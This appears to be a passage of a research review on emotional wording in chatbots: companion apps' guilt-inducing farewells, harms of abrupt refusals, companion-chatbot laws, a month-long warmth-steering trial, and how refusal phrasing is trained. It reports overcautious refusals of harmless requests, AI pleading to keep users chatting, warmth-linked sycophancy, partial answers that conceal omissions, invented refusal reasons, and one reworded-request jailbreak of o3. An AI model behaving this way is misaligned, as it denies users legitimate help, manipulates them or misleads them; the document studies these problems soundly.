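Across the five groups, 75% of the people who wrote back repeated that they were leaving. Many of the extra messages were second goodbyes, which a company would count as engagement. These goodbyes also suggest that people still follow social rules with a chatbot that talks like a person, even though Heyselaar found no sign of the original CASA effect with a desktop computer.

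#### What readers thought of the app

A plea can also drive users away later. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 other people a short exchange from a fictional companion app and asked them to rate their reactions on a 100-point scale. This time the control reply was a flat "Okay. That's all for now".

| Reaction | Control | "I need you!" | "One more thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would consider leaving the app | 46 | 70 | 43 |
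| Would criticise it to others | 35 | 62 | 36 |
| Thinks the company deserves to be sued | 17 | 31 | 17 |

The needy plea served the company poorly, since it kept people chatting the least and put them off nearly as much as the reply that described grabbing them by the arm. "One more thing" kept people chatting the longest without putting them off on any of these measures. The researchers think this is because people don't recognize it as manipulation. But readers rated it as significantly more manipulative than the control reply, so they may have noticed the manipulation and not minded.

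Participants gave these opinions about an imaginary app after a single exchange. The researchers didn't track whether real users left, and people already fond of a companion might find the same plea touching.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. They left out pure role-play, since a character's feelings may not be the user's own. They found at least one behaviour linked to emotional overreliance in 63% of the conversations, and visible harm in 10.5%. Reliance on a companion can be harmless, they stress, and they count it as overreliance when it becomes compulsive, crowds out other relationships or weakens a person's independence. They didn't compare companions that plead with ones that don't, so their results don't show whether pleading causes overreliance.

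### When a warm chatbot turns impersonal

A chatbot can also hurt people by withdrawing its warmth. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked people who use chatbots for mental-health support what it is like when the chatbot refuses to continue. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental-health professionals, then interviewed six users and ten professionals. Only 13 of the surveyed users had experienced such a refusal. The study can show how a refusal feels to some people, but not how common those feelings are.

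One man said that when ChatGPT stopped talking to him, "I felt like I was losing a friend". Another user, who thought of the chatbot as a tool, still felt "kind of betrayed" when it wouldn't help during an online quarrel.

Some of the worst experiences began with a misunderstanding. One man mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, unlike when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt "infantilized", since he already knew he could see a doctor and hadn't asked for advice. Better wording would hardly have helped, because the chatbot had no reason to refuse.

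The interviewees distinguished hard refusals, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", from soft ones, in which the chatbot changes the topic while sounding as if it is continuing the conversation. Both could feel like a break in the relationship. One woman, who relies on chatbots partly because of a disability, found hard refusals shaming but came to prefer them because she could recognise them, whereas soft refusals made her doubt the chatbot that was supposed to support her.

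She thought soft refusals might feel gentler to newcomers. This may explain why Zheng and colleagues' participants, who were talking to each chatbot for the first time, preferred redirection to a direct refusal. A regular user learns to spot the evasions, and so might come to resent partial answers.

The same woman liked a line she had seen in Replika: "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." It puts the blame on the system, while other refusals had told her that she was bringing up something inappropriate. The apology can't explain her preference, because the standard hard refusal also includes one. But the line may be untrue. If the company has blocked a topic, the chatbot isn't learning to discuss it, and a user who believes the line may keep trying.

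#### Referrals to human help

Many refusals in these conversations end with a crisis number or advice to see a professional. One professional said a bare number could make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". Another thought a person who already felt hopeless would conclude that even the AI didn't want to help. The professionals still generally supported referrals, because they thought a chatbot's attempts at crisis support were too unpredictable.

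Users' reactions depended partly on what help they could reach. The man who felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to refer him, and said he lived ten minutes from a crisis centre. Another user worried that calling a crisis line could bring the police to the door. One person turned to Gemini after ChatGPT refused. Another accepted that the machine was only being safe but "still felt like nobody could help me".

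In the survey, users and professionals rated the effects of example refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average rating was 3.49 for immediate effects and 4.07 for long-term effects, close to the neutral midpoint of 4. The examples came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences, so these ratings may be harsher than typical refusals deserve. The ratings are also predictions about other people's conversations, and the researchers didn't follow anyone over time.

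Tang and colleagues argue that a refusal does more damage when the system has first encouraged closeness, so developers should judge the refusal together with the conversation before it. The interviewees' accounts fit this claim, but testing it would require an experiment in which people read the same refusal after a warm or businesslike conversation. In Horstmann and colleagues' study, reactions to a machine-like robot that suddenly pleaded suggest that an abrupt change of tone may attract attention whether the tone becomes warmer or colder.

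#### Grief over a changed companion

When the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from the app in 2023, users reported reactions resembling grief, which De Freitas and colleagues take as a sign of deep emotional bonds. Nguyen and colleagues mention a similar case in which users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed, described losing a relationship. Some also reported anxiety and trouble sleeping.

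These reports are good evidence that attachment to a companion can be real and painful. They can't show how common such grief was, because people who are upset are more likely to speak up than people who delete the app without much distress.

These reports are also weak evidence about the effect of wording. Replika's users had lost something they valued, and a kinder explanation wouldn't have brought it back. It might have spared them some confusion or shame, but we can't tell from the reports how much of their pain came from the loss and how much from the way the chatbot refused.

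### A gentler way to refuse

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) propose the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the damage that Tang's interviewees describe. It refers to psychological harm that occurs when a safety rule suddenly cuts off an emotional conversation. The harm is secondary because the protective measure itself causes it.

Ni and Yang argue by analogy with therapy. A therapist who suddenly ends treatment without preparing the client is abandoning them, which the profession considers unethical. A chatbot has no professional duties, but a user may have confided in it as they would in a therapist. Ni and Yang describe their paper as a viewpoint, and their main example is an anonymous post on the social network RedNote, so the paper can't establish how often this harm occurs.

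Even if clumsy refusals rarely do harm, they could affect many people. Ni and Yang cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, so that would be about a million people a week. If a clumsy refusal made things worse for one in a hundred of them, it would harm about 10,000 people a week.

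Ni and Yang's remedy is the "compassionate completion standard", a refusal in stages:

1. The chatbot explains early on that it has safety rules, before anything goes wrong.
2. When the user raises a risky topic, it slows the conversation down instead of stopping it.
3. It acknowledges the user's distress.
4. It explains in plain language that its rules may limit the topic.
5. It offers a few safe options, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline.
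6. It keeps a steady, caring tone and takes the blame for the limit, as in "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you."
7. It helps the user plan a next step, checks that the plan suits them, and leaves the way open to return.

Much of this matches what Tang's interviewees asked for, including refusals that don't blame the user and early warning about limits. This agreement is mild support, because people can't always predict what would help them, and no trial has tested either pair of proposals.

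The standard could be too slow for a suicidal user. If the chatbot took one message for each stage after the opening explanation, it would not mention a helpline until the fourth message. One of Tang's professionals described a quicker approach, in which a clinician finds out whether the person has a plan, intends to act and has the means, and responds more strongly as the danger rises. A chatbot would need a similar way to assess risk to know when to skip the gentle preamble.

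Some of Ni and Yang's sample wording also implies too much. A line about staying within "what's safe for both of us" suggests that the chatbot is in danger too. Another mentions what the user can work on "when you come back". That may reassure someone who fears rejection, but a companion app that earns money from long conversations could use it as another way to keep people using the app.

### How far this applies to an ordinary refusal

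The farewell experiments aren't evidence against a plain "I'm sorry, I can't", because Jessie, like the robots that protested, pleaded on her own behalf. A plain apology doesn't include such a plea.

The experiments are more relevant to self-feeling claims. About half of the people who answered Jessie's needy plea did so politely, and some reassured her. A user who reads "I feel terrible about this, but I can't look up private addresses" might likewise accept a mistaken refusal out of politeness, writing "don't worry" instead of pointing out that the address belongs to a public office. Other users might get angry, as some did with Jessie. Researchers haven't tested either possibility with refusals.

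Tang's interviews suggest that a stock apology does little to comfort someone who has been confiding in a chatbot. The refusals that hurt her interviewees included "I'm sorry." They objected to the accusation, the sudden change of voice and the generic referral, and leaving out the apology wouldn't have fixed any of these. The same apology is probably harmless when someone asks a businesslike assistant for an address, because they haven't formed a close relationship with it.

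But these two users may be talking to the same product. The woman who preferred hard refusals first used ChatGPT for administrative tasks, then began having very personal conversations with it after a parent died. Using one tone for every refusal will therefore be wrong for some users, even if the assistant was never meant to be a companion.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Lawmakers have begun to restrict how companion chatbots use emotion. China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, are among the broadest. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes them as the country's first rules dedicated to human-like AI services. They cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude customer service, work assistance and education tools that don't. They would not normally apply to an ordinary assistant's refusals.

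China's interim measures on human-like AI interaction services prohibit providers from flattering users into emotional dependence that damages their real relationships, or manipulating them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. The Chinese term for this manipulation is 情感操纵, "emotional manipulation", quoted in a summary of the rules in 郭's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026). The law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 has translated the full text into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

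Article 19 addresses almost exactly the situation that De Freitas and colleagues studied. When a user asks to leave by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and may not continue the interaction to keep the user there. If a typed goodbye counts as such a request, the rule covers both "I need you!" and "I want to say one more thing". A rule about exits has an advantage here over a rule about emotions, because the reply that kept people longest expressed almost no feeling.

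The same rules require some emotional wording. If a user shows extreme emotion, the provider must respond with content that calms them and encourages them to seek help. Providers must also remind people of the time after every two hours of continuous use and give notice before closing a service. That notice might have lessened the shock for Soulmate's users, but the requirement doesn't clearly apply to the removal of one feature, as happened at Replika.

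Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can impose fines of up to 200,000 yuan if a violation harms someone's life or health. That is a small sum for a large company, but regulators can also order it to stop the service.

Xinhua also reports that the major Chinese platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao had recently suspended their AI agent features, without giving their reasons. If the companies were responding to the rules, and users had grown attached to some of those agents, then a measure meant to limit dependence caused the kind of abrupt loss that hurts dependent people most.

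The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (SB 243, 2025) is much narrower. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. Operators must tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also have a procedure for suicidal users that includes referral to a crisis service. Every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

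SB 243 does not ban emotional manipulation, so it does not specifically prevent a companion chatbot from begging an adult to stay. Tang and colleagues also point out that the crisis referrals it requires resemble the generic ones that some of their interviewees found dismissive. In September 2026, California enacted more child-protection laws, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

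Washington and Oregon passed their own laws in March 2026. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that both laws go further than SB 243 in restricting manipulative ways of keeping users engaged.

In Washington, this protection applies only to minors. According to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, operators must take reasonable measures against techniques that draw a minor into an emotional relationship with a chatbot or prolong one. BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, gives simulated distress as an example in its summary of the law. A companion chatbot's message to a minor saying "Please don't leave, I need you!" would therefore probably break the law.

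Washington's law exempts general virtual assistants, while California's exempts chatbots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general assistant that can also meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship might therefore count as a companion chatbot under California's law, even if its developer sells it for work.

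## A month with warmer and colder versions of one model

The experiments with Jessie, the pleading companion, lasted only minutes. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which about 2,000 people talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, with its warmth randomly varied. The trial is the best evidence so far on the effects of emotional language over time. But the warm versions did much more than express emotion, and the conversations gave the chatbot little reason to refuse anything.

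### Setting the warmth

Kirk and colleagues made the model warmer or colder with a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations at one stage of its processing to push its style in a chosen direction. Telling a chatbot to be warm is the simplest method, but users can undo that by asking it to behave differently.

To find the right numbers, the researchers had language models write thousands of pairs of replies, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. After that, they could set the warmth with a single number, λ:

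steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The researchers applied five strengths to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The model was coldest and most formal at −1, unchanged at 0, and warmest at +1. Strengths of −0.5 and +0.5 produced milder versions of the extremes.

The warm end, which Kirk and colleagues call "relationship-seeking", had six features: humour, a distinct personality, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure that increased over time, and signs that the AI was invested in the user. Only one of these, simulated emotion, involved the AI claiming to have feelings.

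The steering was hard to override. When the researchers simulated users who asked the model to "act more like a tool" or like a close friend, its warmth score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Models that had only been told how to behave shifted by about four points. In a separate test with 297 people, warmth ratings rose steadily with λ, and the replies stayed about equally coherent.

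The vector also made the model more sycophantic, or more likely to agree with users whether or not they were right. Its average sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. Some of the apparent effect of warmth could therefore come from the model agreeing more.

Kirk and colleagues also scored the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as Llama at λ = 0.27, so ordinary chatbots were already slightly warm.

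### The trial

The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults for the four-week study, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation. Each person talked to the same version throughout, for five to ten minutes a day. Half chose from a menu of personal topics such as health, careers and relationships, and the other half debated UK policy. The researchers also randomly gave half the participants a model that remembered earlier conversations. In a second study, 1,506 people had one session and, about a month later, answered more questions.

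The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. Each figure is either an average over the trial or a measurement at its end. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| AI is likeable or engaging | 5.4 to 7.4 points higher |
| AI is helpful | 0.2 higher (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 higher |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 higher |
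| Reliance on the AI | 2.7 higher |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 higher |
| AI is more like a friend than a tool | 14.5 higher |
| AI seems conscious | 11.0 higher |
| AI really is conscious or has feelings | 4.9 higher |

The first row gives a range because the paper's figures for likeability and engagingness may be swapped. Its text gives 7.4 points for likeability and 5.4 for engagingness, but it also reports that the engagingness gap shrank from 11 points to 4, which would average about 7.5.

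These figures probably overstate the effect of making an ordinary chatbot warmer, because the researchers compared the warmer versions with ones they had deliberately made cold.

The trial also provides little evidence about trust. Its "reliance" measure combines two questions, one about whether participants wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and one about whether they had used its information or advice that week. The first is closer to attachment, and the second is about user compliance. Neither shows whether people relied on the AI when it was right. Participants also discussed moral dilemmas and charitable donations with the AI. Those results would have been better evidence of its influence, but Kirk and colleagues are saving them for another paper.

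### Why moderate warmth did best

People liked the moderately warm version more than the warmest one, and it also produced the most attachment. To describe this pattern, the researchers fitted a curve of the form:

rating = a + bλ + cλ² + dλ³

They found that b was positive while c and d were negative. The first term raises the rating as warmth increases, and the other two pull it back down at high strengths. With made-up values of 10 for b and −5 for both c and d, the moderately warm version (λ = 0.5) would score about 3 points above the unchanged model, and the warmest version (λ = 1) would score the same as the unchanged model. The trial tested only five strengths, so it can't show exactly where the rating peaks.

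The belief that AI really is conscious didn't follow this curve but rose linearly with λ. The warmest version therefore changed people's beliefs the most, even though they liked it less than the moderate one. A company that tracked only satisfaction ratings might notice that its chatbot had become too gushing, but it wouldn't notice the change in users' beliefs.

### Less appeal, more sadness

After the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired a little of the warm versions and got used to the cold ones. Ratings of helpfulness stayed stable. Preference training usually relies on judgements of short exchanges, so it would reward the early advantage without accounting for the later decline.

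Sadness at the end of the week's conversations, by contrast, rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the warm versions. The increase, calculated from the researchers' estimates, was roughly 2.5 points a week with the warmest version and 1.3 with the coldest. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed, and the decline was fastest with the warm versions.

Kirk and colleagues interpret this using the distinction between "liking" and "wanting" from research on addiction, in which people can go on wanting something that they enjoy less and less. However, most of the rise in sadness came in the final week. The question was about being sad that the conversations "are finished this week", which meant a weekend's break in the first three weeks and the end of the study in the fourth. People may have been reacting to the study ending rather than growing steadily more attached.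 This can't explain why sadness was higher with the warm versions, since everyone faced the same ending.

The word "attachment" should also be used with some caution. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies that concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the evidence does not show true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. A person can be sad that a pleasant daily chat is over without being addicted or attached in that sense.

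#### Saying goodbye

The researchers also used a behavioral measure of attachment. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time, but the pay was the same. The AI had no chance to influence the choice, unlike companion apps that send emotional appeals to departing users.

After four weeks, 44% of people said goodbye, compared with 28% of those who had only one session. The rate after one session suggests that many goodbyes come from politeness or curiosity, as CASA would predict. The higher rate after four weeks may reflect a bond, although the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the longer or shorter study.

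Overall, people were no more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones. The moderately warm version got the most goodbyes, but the coldest version also got many, perhaps because people wondered how it would respond. About 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% for the other versions.

#### One extra person in 20

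Kirk and colleagues sorted people into four groups by whether their liking for the AI and their sadness rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 19%. Another 13% liked the AI more without becoming sadder. The remaining 23% liked the AI less but became sadder at the end of each week, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency.

They then calculated how many people would have to use a warm version instead of a cold one for one more person to show this last pattern. Epidemiologists call this the number needed to harm:

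number needed to harm = 1 / (share with the pattern in the warm group − share in the cold group)

The answer was 20, so the shares differed by about 5 percentage points. With the reported odds ratio of 1.32, this implies shares of roughly 26% and 21%. The answer was 12 when comparing people who discussed personal topics with a warm version to people who debated policy with a cold one.

"Harm" is a strong word for this. The groups depend only on the direction of change, so someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts as showing signs of dependency. The warm versions also started with higher ratings, so they had further to fall as the novelty wore off. The figure is good evidence that warmth changes how people's feelings develop, but it doesn't mean one user in 20 becomes dependent in the everyday sense.

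### Well-being after a month

People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm version than a cold one, by about 3 points, but this benefit shrank over the month and did not lead to better health. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The warm and cold groups differed by 0.02 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.05 in social health, and neither difference was significant. The confidence intervals are narrow enough that an effect much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation is unlikely in either direction, at least within a month.

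The topic mattered a little more than the warmth. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.09 standard deviations. Compared with the single-session group, the policy group had improved and the personal group had stayed the same, so Kirk and colleagues think personal conversations were more a missed opportunity than a direct harm.

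A chatbot may also affect people's social lives without any emotional conversation. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most used AI mainly for productivity. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely and met more people in person, partly because they asked other people for help. Removing emotional wording from a chatbot's replies wouldn't prevent that kind of effect.

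### Believing that the AI shares your feelings

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another month-long experiment, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. At the end, people who thought the AI was affected by their emotions and shared them were more emotionally dependent on it. This seems like direct evidence against having chatbots claim feelings, since a chatbot that says "I feel terrible" encourages that belief.

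But this is only a correlation, and a weak one, with a coefficient of 0.04 on a five-point scale of dependence. The researchers didn't assign people to hold the belief. They asked about it at the end of the month, when people had already become more or less dependent, so dependence could have led to the belief. Someone who misses a chatbot, for example, may prefer to think that it cares. A third factor, such as a trusting personality, could also produce both. Fang and colleagues say these results suggest hypotheses but don't test them.

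By contrast, people who thought the AI recognised their negative emotions and expressed concern socialised slightly more with other humans at the end of the month. The two beliefs roughly match the difference between an AI claiming to have feelings and an AI expressing empathy, and the results favour expressing empathy. This evidence has the same weaknesses, though, so it is more a reason to run an experiment than to change a chatbot.

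Fang and colleagues randomised how people communicated with the AI. One group typed, another spoke to a neutral voice, and a third spoke to an "engaging" voice instructed to be more emotionally expressive. After adjustment for time spent, both voice groups were less dependent than the text group, and the gap was larger for the engaging voice. So the version designed to be more emotional did not make people more dependent, at least at average levels of use. With longer daily use, the advantages of both voices faded.

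Even this comparison is hard to interpret. People spent longer with the engaging voice than with text, about 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4, and people who spent longer tended to be more dependent. Adjusting for time therefore leaves out any dependence the engaging voice caused by keeping people talking longer. The text version's replies were also empathetic more often than those of either voice, at 47%. Empathetic wording alone can't explain how the groups ranked on dependence, because the neutral voice was the least empathetic, at 29%, yet its users' dependence fell between that of the other two groups.

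### Which ingredient did the work

Kirk and colleagues varied all six components of warmth together, so they can't say what each one contributed. Other researchers have varied some of them separately.

In *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 2,240 conversations, most of which featured one of 13 companion-like chatbot behaviours, including claiming to have emotions, desires, a personal history, a body or a relationship with the user. They then asked 628 Americans, and later 3,646 people in four countries, to rate the chatbots.

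On average, these behaviours made readers like and trust the chatbot slightly less. Claiming a romantic relationship with the user, as in "Well, my darling", had the worst effect, lowering every rating. Claims of desires, a body or an ability to reason also made Americans less willing to rely on the chatbot for information. Anthis and colleagues don't list claims of emotion among the significant effects for the American sample. But their example, "I find these perspectives so intriguing", is mild, and a chatbot that says it feels terrible might get a different reaction.

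These readers disliked the kind of behaviour that Kirk's participants liked in moderation. The most likely reason is that they were reading someone else's conversation, where endearments can seem embarrassing or out of place. Calling a user "my darling" is also closer to the strongest version in Kirk's trial than to the moderate one.

Agreement could also account for some of the effect of warmth. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Every version of the AI had the same instructions about tone and differed only in how it responded to people's views. People felt more understood by the version that agreed with them than by a neutral one. They also became less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Kirk's vector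 increased agreement along with emotional language, so people may have felt understood partly because the model agreed with them.

Ibrahim's participants felt more understood as the weeks passed, while Kirk's felt less understood. The two teams asked different questions, and half of Kirk's participants were debating policy, so the results don't necessarily conflict. But they suggest that the decline in Kirk's trial isn't a general rule about chatbots.

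Repeated personal conversations with a standard chatbot may also be enough to create some attachment, without any change in the chatbot's wording. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) had 89 people use ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini for social and emotional conversations for five weeks, while 60 others used AI as usual. Reported attachment rose by about 33 percentage points in the first group. That is a large change, but the suggested activities included trying to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the AI, so some people may simply have reported doing what the researchers asked.

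### From warm conversations to refusals and apologies

Kirk's results are weaker evidence about refusals and apologies than about warmth in general. Simulated emotion was only one part of the warmth, and it ran through whole conversations, whereas an apology is usually a single sentence. Kirk and colleagues don't report how often the AI refused or apologised, but a chat about someone's career or a debate about UK policy rarely calls for a refusal, so the emotion was probably mostly enthusiasm and sympathy rather than regret about saying no.

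#### An occasional "I'm sorry"

The trial gives no reason to worry about an occasional stock phrase of regret. People in the four-week study spent about 100 to 200 minutes in their daily conversations, and the vector affected every reply. Two polite words in a refusal are far less exposure than that, and Llama at λ = 0 presumably used such phrases too.

In the single-session study, people who had talked to a warm version were no more likely to say goodbye at the end of the conversation than those who had talked to a cold one. A month later, the two groups didn't differ significantly in their wish for AI companionship or their beliefs about AI consciousness. If a whole warm conversation has no detectable effect after a month, one "I'm sorry" is very unlikely to have one. It could still immediately affect whether a user accepts the refusal, which this trial didn't measure.

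#### Repeated claims to feel

The case against an AI repeatedly claiming to have feelings is stronger, though indirect. The warm versions claimed emotions and experiences day after day, and after a month people were more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, feels emotions, and experiences pleasure and pain. These claims probably contributed to the change. Of the six ingredients, they are among the most likely causes because they match what people came to believe. Humour, for example, seems a less likely cause.

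Most participants remained sceptical, and a shift of 5 points out of 100 is modest. But they talked to the AI for only a few minutes a day. Someone who works with a coding agent all afternoon could read "I feel terrible about this" more often in a week than Kirk's participants did in a month. Warmth may affect users even when the subject is impersonal, as it often is at work, since the warm versions increased the AI's appeal about as much in policy debates as in personal conversations.

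The evidence against AI claims of emotion is weaker for attachment, because self-disclosure, signs of investment in the user or constant agreement could have caused the sadness without them. To test whether the claims themselves have an effect, researchers could repeat the four-week trial with a steering vector trained on pairs of replies that differ only in whether the AI claims an emotion. The trial would also need to include some refusals and mistakes by the AI.

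## Wordings that could be trained instead

A developer who wants a chatbot to stop writing "I feel terrible about this" has to choose what it should write instead. The table compares six candidate wordings for refusals and corrections and labels the evidence for each judgement. "Direct" means an experiment varied this kind of wording in a chatbot's refusals or corrections and measured the outcome or, for truthfulness, that someone examined what such replies contain or leave out. "Indirect" means the evidence comes from robots, ordinary answers, whole conversations or a related outcome. "None" means nobody seems to have studied the question.

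| Wording | Trust | User compliance | Attachment | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret formula | May help after a real mistake (indirect) | Unknown for refusals; a well-timed apology got people to follow a robot again (indirect) | Probably no effect (indirect) | Harmless if users hear it as a courtesy (indirect) |
| Empathic statement | No better than facts in a plain chat window (direct) | May make people accept wrong answers (indirect) | May increase if constant (indirect) | Depends on guessing the user's situation correctly (none) |
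| Self-feeling claim | No gain, perhaps a small loss (indirect) | Can win concessions when joined to a plea (indirect) | May increase if repeated (indirect) | Poor, since models' reports match their states badly (indirect) |
| Neutral first person with a reason | No clear change (direct) | Unknown, though people dislike the refusal less (indirect) | Unknown (none) | Good if the reason is real, but models sometimes invent reasons (indirect) |
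| Impersonal wording | About the same as "I" (indirect) | About the same as "I" (indirect) | Unknown (none) | Claims no feelings, but can disguise a rule as an inability (none) |
| Partial answer without a refusal phrase | Unknown, though people would use the chatbot again (indirect) | Unknown (none) | Unknown (none) | Poor, since it conceals what is missing (direct) |

Only three of the 24 judgements rest on direct evidence, each from a single study. The evidence on empathic statements comes from the AI doctor experiment, the evidence on reasons from Nahar's study, and the evidence on partial answers from Zheng and colleagues' study.

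A neutral first-person reply that gives a true reason has the fewest known drawbacks. Claims that the model has feelings have the weakest case, because they may increase attachment and give users little reliable information, without any known gain in trust. Even a wording that people like can be a bad one to train, because the training may also change which requests a model refuses and how often its answers are right.

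### Stock refusals and harmless requests

The simplest way to teach a wording is fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, used fine-tuning to find out why models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. For example, a model that has learned to refuse "How do I blow up a house?" may also refuse "How do I blow up a balloon?"

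The researchers started with models that had no assistant training and fine-tuned them on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals of harmful requests. They kept the requests the same and varied the refusals. Some refusals had a stock opening such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot…" followed by a reason, and others gave only the reason. In another version, the researchers replaced the stock opening with 15 different ones, some formal, some concise and some empathetic. One was "Regrettably, I cannot assist with this type of request", and another began "I want to be helpful, but".

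These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The last column covers two sets of harmful requests:

| Refusals in the training data | Harmless requests refused, fully or partly | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and a reason | 60% | 2% and 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and a reason | 55% | 2% and 4% |
| 15 varied refusals and a reason | 45% | 2% and 2% |
| Reason alone | 35% | 2% and 6% |
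| Reason alone, naming what the user asked for | 25% | 4% and 5% |

Varying the phrase cut wrong refusals from 60% to 45%, and dropping it cut them to 35%. Repetition seems to cause more of the problem than the apology does. Even "Thank you for asking!", which contains no regret or refusal, led to many wrong refusals when it opened every reply to a harmful request. The experiment can't show whether empathetic openings worked better than curt ones, because the researchers mixed all 15 openings in the same training data.

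Kim and Kim think that a model learns to connect the repeated opening with risky-sounding words and relies less on what the user means. To test this, they added the stock refusal only to replies whose requests contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" requests that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. When it was "money", the share for "money" requests fell from 60% to 36%. But the share for "money" requests also fell to 42% when they chose any of the other four words, so the effect is less specific than their explanation suggests.

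Training on reasons alone still led to far fewer wrong refusals when the reasoning was a single sentence, about as long as a stock refusal, so length doesn't fully explain the benefit. The pattern also held in models of around 70 billion parameters and with up to 2,048 training refusals. On harder tests designed to trick a model into harmful answers, the models trained on reasons alone were about as safe as those that also learned the stock refusal.

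A reason alone can sound like a lecture, which people tend to dislike. When the researchers asked how to blow up a house, the Llama model trained on reasons alone began "It is highly illegal and dangerous" and went on to recommend following the law. It also never said that it was refusing. A developer could instead put an explicit refusal after the reason. When Kim and Kim moved the stock refusal to the middle or end of the reply, wrong refusals fell to about 45%, the same as with 15 varied openings.

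### Reward models and partial answers

Preference training can change the habits a model first learned from fine-tuning on examples. If the reward model scores a wording badly, the chatbot will probably stop using it. Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models from a public leaderboard, along with GPT-4o acting as a judge. They used 45 questions that sound innocent and 440 that sound harmful, each with a harmless motive, a harmful one or none. Every question came with five replies, ranging from a direct refusal to a full answer.

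These six systems score on different scales, so the researchers measured how far each score lay from that system's own average:

z = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Partial answers often ranked last among the four kinds of refusal, although users had liked them best. When the motive was harmful, several systems gave their highest scores to direct refusals, which users had liked least. The results are mixed, though, because most of the systems favoured full and partial answers to innocent-sounding questions until a harmful motive appeared.

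The systems' rankings also differed. Two systems scored full answers to harmful-sounding questions highest whatever the motive, while others ranked those answers lower. Two developers who start with the same example refusals but train with different reward models could therefore end up with chatbots that refuse differently.

Zheng and colleagues assume that users' ratings are the right standard when they say that reward models "undervalue" partial answers. A reward model designed to reward openness should give a low score to a reply that conceals an omission. The researchers also didn't compare refusals with and without an apology, so it is unknown whether reward models give higher scores to refusals that include "I'm sorry".

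#### OpenAI's safe-completion training

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that favours partial answers and useful refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company had previously trained models to judge the user's intent and then either answer fully or refuse, which made them easy to mislead. For example, OpenAI's o3 refused a blunt request to explain how to ignite fireworks material from a distance, but gave full details when the same request was worded like an engineering exercise.

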